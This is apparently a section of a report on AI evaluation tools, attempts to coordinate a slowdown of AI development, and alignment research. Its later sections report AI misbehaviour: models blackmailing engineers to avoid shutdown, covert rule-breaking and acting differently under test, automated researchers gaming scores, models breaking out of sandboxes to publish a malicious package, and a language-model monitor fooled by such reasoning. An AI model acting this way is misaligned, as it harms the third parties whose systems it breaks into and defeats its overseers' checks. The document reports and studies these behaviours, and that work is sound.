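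Inspect had over 50 contributors within months of its release and now has more than 240. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework. Apollo said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". This is one organisation's testimony, which UK AISI chose to publish, but the claim is plausible because every group that tests models needs much the same software.

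A companion library, Inspect Evals, collects the evaluations themselves. Its users include UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the evaluation group METR. Without it, researchers would often have to get old code from separate, unmaintained projects to run. They use the library to study, for example, whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

These tools complement alignment research. In Gan's race model, they probably raise the safety yield, because the same researchers learn more in a month. They are of little use without that research, since somebody has to work out what to test for and what to do when a model fails. Two governments that run the same evaluation can compare results, which might help them check compliance with a common rule. But if no rule exists, a developer whose model fails can still release it.

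Maintenance is a weak point even here. The Inspect Evals maintainers have a page on Manifund, a site where projects seek charitable funding, and say they work on best practices and supporting tools when they have capacity.

### Building together and holding back together

An example with invented numbers shows why success at building software doesn't imply success at restraint. Suppose ten rival companies use the same program. Adapting it to run on its own chips costs a company 2 and earns it 3, so the company does the work whatever the others do. A security review also costs 2 but is worth 0.5 to each of the ten companies. The total benefit is 5, but a company that paid for the whole review itself would lose 1.5. If each waits for another to pay, the review never happens, which is roughly what went wrong with OpenSSL.

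Now suppose there are ten AI companies. Slowing down costs a company 2 in lost business but makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth 0.5 to each of the ten. As before, a company that slows down alone loses 1.5. If all ten slow down, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. But any one of them could then gain another 1.5 by returning to full speed.

Restraint therefore has the same incentive problem as security review, which is the kind of work open source has supplied worst. The problem is harder to solve for restraint because one donor can pay for a review that protects everybody, but when one cautious company slows down, its rivals can keep going. Full publication would remove the race in Gan's model, but a lab that is ahead has little reason to give up its advantage.

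The freedom to leave also has opposite effects on open-source projects and on agreements to slow AI development. After Heartbleed, the developers of the operating system OpenBSD forked OpenSSL to create LibreSSL, and OpenSSL's users could switch or carry on as before. If a company leaves an agreement to slow down, it gains on the companies that stay and exposes them to more danger, so the agreement has to penalize leaving.

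Open-source developers do sometimes show restraint together. In the months before PHP's October release, many people at rival hosting companies knew about the flaws, and most kept quiet. But a leak would have endangered their own servers, and keeping quiet didn't lose them any business. They also had to keep quiet only until the patches were public, much less time than the almost six years of Gan's best rule.

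The GPL is closer to a binding rule, because it makes companies disclose their improvements and courts can enforce it. A phone maker that breaks it can lose the right to distribute Linux, which is a serious penalty. AI companies rely heavily on open-source software, but its developers couldn't use the same method to limit AI research, because a licence that restricts what people may use a program for isn't open source by the standard definition.

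## Attempts to coordinate on AI, and what held them back

A software licence can't limit the speed of AI research, so people who want a common rule have to persuade rival companies or governments to adopt one. At least five obstacles can stop them:

- Missing information. The parties don't know how serious the danger is, or don't know that the others are worried too.
- Opposed interests. At least one party would do better without the agreement, even if everyone kept it.
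- Inability to commit. Everyone prefers shared restraint to a race, but each party would gain by breaking its promise and nothing stops it.
- Inability to verify. The parties can't tell whether the others are keeping their promises.
- Law. The agreement would be illegal, or the people who want it have no authority to impose it.

Forecasts and deliberation can supply missing information, and a good mediator may find terms that suit parties with different interests. None of these can punish a company for breaking a promise, inspect its data centres or change the law. An obstacle counts as decisive here if removing it alone would probably have led to a limit on AI development. Some attempts faced several obstacles at once, so better information alone could not have made them succeed.

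### The pause letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

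Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A company in a race has an interest in believing this, but there is also a real disagreement about what a pause would achieve. Commitment and verification hardly came up, because the developers did not want the pause.

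In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, say which risks they considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its promise depended on what competitors did. Since the companies had already accepted the principle, the decisive obstacle was probably that they could not bind themselves to it.

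### Public agreement, then a lawsuit

By September 2026, the heads of the leading companies agreed about the danger to a surprising extent. On the 12th, Amodei called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

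Their public positions were already so close that a forecasting tournament or a facilitator could hardly have brought them closer. But saying that everyone should slow down does not commit the speaker to doing so. Senior employees of several laboratories had already described the difficulty in a joint statement in July, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

Amodei proposed to deal with this in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first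 step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. It could not take the second step alone, and American competition law may stop the companies from taking it together.

On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, on behalf of other subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claims that the leaders' statements on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They accept that any one company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to rivals agreeing on restraint among themselves.

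The suit may well fail, because American courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than rivals taking similar public positions. A contract with dates and limits would do far more to slow the race, but it would also be much easier to challenge in court, and a safety motive might not protect it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

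Courts don't enforce illegal contracts, so if one company broke an illegal private agreement to slow down, the others could not sue it. This makes it even harder for companies to commit to slowing down.

Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A waiver only for conversations would let companies share what they know about risks but would not give them an enforceable limit.

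In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should set its own pace and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If every company slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead, so rivals have some reason to distrust the terms. That is a good argument for having a government write the rule, which would also largely avoid the antitrust problem.

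### The White House Accord

The American government did act eleven days after the lawsuit, but it did not write a rule. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

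1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The company should also make sure that its models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

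None of this limits speed, so under Gan's model the accord would not slow the race. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works perfectly while the company trains stronger models as fast as it can. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Opposed interests probably kept a speed limit out of the accord. Trump wanted to press ahead and had rejected calls for regulation, so his government, which had the authority to impose a limit, did not want one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

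The companies had mixed interests. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products on the day of the signing. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings about safety months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. If the report is accurate, the executives had the information and did not act on it, and they might have ignored a better forecast too.

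The accord could still make a later limit easier to enforce. Outside evaluators who already know a company's systems would be well placed to check its speed, and the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

### Limits on what a model may be able to do

A speed limit needs a measure of speed, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was about the text that actually followed, so better models have lower perplexity. For example, if a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, called the loss, would be about 1.39. The perplexity would be e^1.39, or about 4, meaning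 that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on this and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

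*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, no amount of alignment research could replace a shared limit on superintelligence, whereas most of this debate is about whether coordination can substitute for alignment.

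The limits could loosen as people grow more confident in the safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since having to meet a condition before going further can delay a company. But a company under commercial pressure may become confident too easily, so much depends on who judges the safeguards.

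Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on loss because loss misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as its developers want. It doesn't count towards pretraining loss, so a company could reach its limit and still make its models much more capable.

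Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this loophole using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Among reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. An advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months (12 ÷ 0.52), with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to the leading companies, which would have a strong incentive to put more effort into whatever the cap left out. Even so, several extra months for safety research at each stage could be worthwhile.

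*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the decision to publish the figures, but also quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. A measure that could verify a limit also helps to rank rivals, which may make a close race more dangerous. It would be safer for evaluators to see the exact figures and tell competitors only whether each company was within its limit.

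Evaluators could also watch several measures at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A company might escape a cap on perplexity by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but that shift should show up in how it divides its computing power.

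Two fierce competitors gave each other sensitive data within weeks, so they may be closer to agreement than they were in 2024. They still lack a limit that is hard to game, someone to check compliance, and a penalty for crossing it. Forecasts could help them choose where to set the limit, but they would need evaluators to check compliance and probably a government to enforce the penalty.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

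No agreement between American companies would bind Chinese ones, so a limit that covers everyone needs governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

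The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and can't make binding law. Any text would therefore have to be acceptable to a White House that prefers companies to police themselves. Opposed interests look like the main obstacle to a stronger agreement. The subjects Britain has listed don't include a limit on the speed of AI development.

Governments might more easily agree to disclose AI incidents. An AI system that escapes control in one country can do damage in another, and governments give up much less by reporting incidents than by slowing down development. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the United States has already taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. An AI mediator might help negotiate disclosure agreements, because the negotiators would mostly want the same thing and need to settle the wording. But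 they might settle on wording too vague to oblige anyone to do anything.

### The ozone treaty and its scientists

Governments have sometimes used shared science to tighten an agreement over time. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty requires them to review its limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and a third the technical and economic options for replacing the chemicals.

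The original treaty only halved production of the main CFCs. As the evidence grew worse and substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date to 1996. The treaty made such changes unusually easy. If countries fail to reach consensus, they can speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the result binds even those that voted against it. Countries had therefore agreed in advance how new evidence could change the rules. Most of the forecasting programmes in governments and companies lacked such an agreement.

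But governments signed the treaty before they set up the panels under it, so the panels didn't create the agreement. Scientists had warned about CFCs since 1974, and the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 made the warning much harder to ignore. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the substitutes. Countries that joined the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't, and a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs.

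Verification worked partly because CFCs stay in the air for decades, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

AI developers could copy the panels and the voting rule fairly easily. The incentives are harder to copy, because a chemical company could switch to another product, but nobody yet sells a safe substitute for a more capable model. An unusually powerful training run also leaves no trace in the atmosphere that other countries could measure.

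### Listening for nuclear tests

Seismologists can tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake by the depth and location of the source, and by comparing the strength of the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. An earthquake happens when two masses of rock slip past each other, while an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so an explosion tends to produce weaker surface waves relative to the interior ones.

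In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 land stations to monitor a complete test ban. New American data soon suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to identify than the scientists had thought. On-site inspections might have settled the doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union feared they would be used for spying. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

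In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each side could detect the banned tests without entering the other's territory. Verification seems to have determined which tests the treaty covered, but it was not the only obstacle to a wider ban, because both countries still wanted to develop new weapons. They carried out most of their nuclear tests underground after signing.

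Measurement helped again with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and they ratified the treaty in 1990.

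Today a worldwide network can detect even small nuclear explosions, and it picked up all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. The network supports a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most countries have stopped testing anyway. Good monitoring made a ban practical, but governments that wanted to keep the option of testing still refused to commit to one.

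Deterrence also requires both detection and punishment. In the earlier invented example, an AI company gained 1.5 by secretly returning to full speed. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 3 for the expected penalty to outweigh that gain. If they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed 15. Better monitoring can therefore partly make up for weak penalties, but it can't deter a company that faces no penalty.

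Large AI data centres are easy to find because they use enormous amounts of electricity and show up on satellite images. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are training a stronger model, serving customers or doing alignment research. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records, and governments would track who bought the chips. This system could reveal a forbidden run without showing inspectors everything else, but it needs cooperation from chip makers and access to data centres in rival countries.

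Rules based on computing power can also go out of date. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's 2025 safety law uses that figure to define a frontier model, so a limit set at that level would have missed most of them. Outsiders have typically overestimated the computing power behind Claude models, which suggests that they can't judge a company's progress well without access to its records.

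### Plan A and a pause without an end date

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of what a successful agreement might look like. Its authors recommend the plan but don't predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and researchers use the extra ten years to work on alignment. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue.

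In the meantime, governments limit AI progress and robot production, but average wealth still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. This should make the deal easier to accept, because people can enjoy most of the benefits of AI while they wait. It also makes the deal harder to police, because the world would be full of chips and robots that someone could use to break it.

A reader of the announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, including the idea of a race with China. The reader also thought a government that held this view would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. Plan A therefore first needs leaders to change their view, and tools that improve judgement could help with that. It then needs inspectors, penalties and two rival governments that continue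 to want the deal.

Amodei opposes a complete stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In both plans, the purpose of coordination is to give alignment researchers time. If those researchers made no progress, a delay of fixed length would mostly postpone the danger.

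Only a pause that lasted as long as alignment remained unsolved could substitute for technical alignment work, and even then only for the work of aligning superintelligence. People would still use the AI systems the agreement allowed, and those would need alignment too. The agents that attacked outside systems in 2026, for example, were far from superintelligent.

The longer the pause had to last, the more likely it would be to collapse at some point. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting fifty and a 13% chance of lasting a century. Countries might renew it after a collapse, but a developer might finish a dangerous system before they did. The resulting harm would depend partly on what alignment researchers had learned during the pause, so even firm believers in an indefinite pause have good reason to keep funding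 alignment research.

Enforcement would probably also get harder. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors who began by watching a few huge data centres would eventually have to watch ordinary office buildings. Governments could slow this by restricting research on algorithms, but this research needs few people and little equipment, so governments would have to supervise scientists as well as chips.

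An indefinite pause would therefore need to cover every country that could build a dangerous system, including those that become able to do so later. Its limits would have to tighten as algorithms improved, perhaps by a vote like the one in the Montreal Protocol, and its penalties would have to survive changes of government. Countries that gave up an advantage would want something in return, as poorer countries did under that treaty. All the countries in the pause would also need to agree on a test for when alignment is solved, which only alignment researchers could design. Without one, each country could declare success when it wanted to leave.

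## What technical alignment research has delivered

Alignment researchers have made some progress even without a pause. Since 2025 they have found training methods that sharply reduce several kinds of bad behaviour in tests. But in 2026, models that had gone through alignment training broke into real computer systems.

### From human ratings to written principles

Training on human feedback began as a way to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily define. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare about 900 pairs of short clips.

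The reward model scores each answer the language model gives. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are their scores. If A leads by one point, the predicted probability is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Developers train the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the language model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

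In 2022 Anthropic replaced the human ratings of harmful answers with written principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model also replaced the raters in comparing pairs of answers. The current version of these principles, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have.

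Much of today's chatbots' ability to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests comes from these methods. But the early training data consisted mostly of conversations, and companies now use the same models as agents that send emails, write software and run other programs.

### Teaching a model why

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional firms, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tool use. In an unfamiliar role, the models seem to have fallen back on patterns from their original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines.

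The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of the model on different material:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI declining a similar temptation lowered the rate to 15%.
- Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.
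- Conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma also lowered it to about 1%, with a twenty-eighth as much text.

The third result is the most encouraging because those conversations barely resemble the tests. Training on near copies of a test can hide a problem without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

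In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

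A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception. In their tests, this cut the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake, from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model wrote more often that it might be taking a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

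Fixing one failure has not prevented others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cases in which models from several developers secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled data to influence later results. The researchers were looking for failures, so the cases show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in real use.

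### Letting AI do the research

Alignment research might keep up with capabilities more easily if AI could do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix one failure at a time in a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data, and the researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

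The measure of success was how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. For example, a model that improves from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closes half of its gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results across benchmarks, which rewards balanced progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another counts as 40%, and if a method fails to improve on any one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

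| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
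| Sycophancy | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage, because each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

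In a more ambitious test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced these scores.

A monitor confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate its results in other ways.

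An earlier experiment is a reason to be cautious about such results. In April, Anthropic reported that its agents had recovered 97% of the performance that a strong model loses when it learns from a weaker teacher, compared with 23% for two human researchers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the gains then vanished in production.

Another version of the August paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). "Well-characterized" is an important qualification, since an agent can't improve a score until someone has noticed the failure and built a test for it. In the technical report on the April experiment, Anthropic's researchers call designing such tests the main bottleneck.

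### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic had no test for the failure that caused the most trouble in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. Anthropic then examined the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

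In all four cases, a model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to find secret text on a fictional target. It had been told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

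Anthropic first blamed the setup, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier events, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Clearer evidence had little effect on what the model did, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete its task. It found no sign in these cases that any model had a goal of its own or had tried to hide what it was doing.

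The open connection can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took a series of unauthorised actions.

Newer models do better in a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after writing, correctly this time, that the situation was fake.

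Anthropic already had a method that would probably have helped. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that included impossible tasks and rewarded the model on those tasks only for accepting failure. A second version was trained without these tasks and discouraged from asking needless questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

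A later experiment suggests that leaving out the exercises made the released model's reasoning more biased. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, added a wider set of such exercises, and scored the result for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average fell from 5.2 at the starting point to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. The failure was partly one of judgement, because the company gave up a useful safeguard when its tests understated the benefit.

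The incidents also bear on proposals to have AI monitor compliance with an agreement. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An AI inspector checking a rival company's systems might be misled just as easily.

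### Safe agents in careless teams

The models in these incidents worked alone, but developers increasingly use teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves responsibly by itself also does so in a team.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those 28 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to weigh lives against money.

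Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or from the team's behaviour on a different task.

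Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients and to try to fix it. Across all the models, programs written by a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than those written by teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. In the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

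Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task and closed most of the gap on the news task for all but one model.

Any organisation could use these remedies without changing how the models are trained. In this case, better coordination among machines, rather than people, let developers keep the benefit of alignment training they had already done. The study covers only Claude models, and nobody yet knows whether the remedies work as well for other models.

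### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some critics object that alignment research makes AI products more useful and so hastens the dangers it is meant to prevent. Training on human feedback is their best example. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT used the same technique later that year, and its success drew money and competitors into the industry.

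A related worry is that companies may present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks track capability across a few dozen language models. It combined each model's results on standard tests into one capability score, then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could improve its results on either benchmark just by training a larger model.

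But those correlations could arise entirely because capable models do well on tests of knowledge, so they don't show that safety research makes models more capable. On benchmarks of how a model tends to behave, more capable models did worse, both at avoiding sycophancy (a correlation of −67%) and at behaving ethically in text adventure games (−50%).

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). With so few models, both numbers are rough. The paper also shows how misleading a headline safety score can be. On one benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

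If more capable models don't automatically behave better, somebody has to work on their behaviour directly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general progress would predict.

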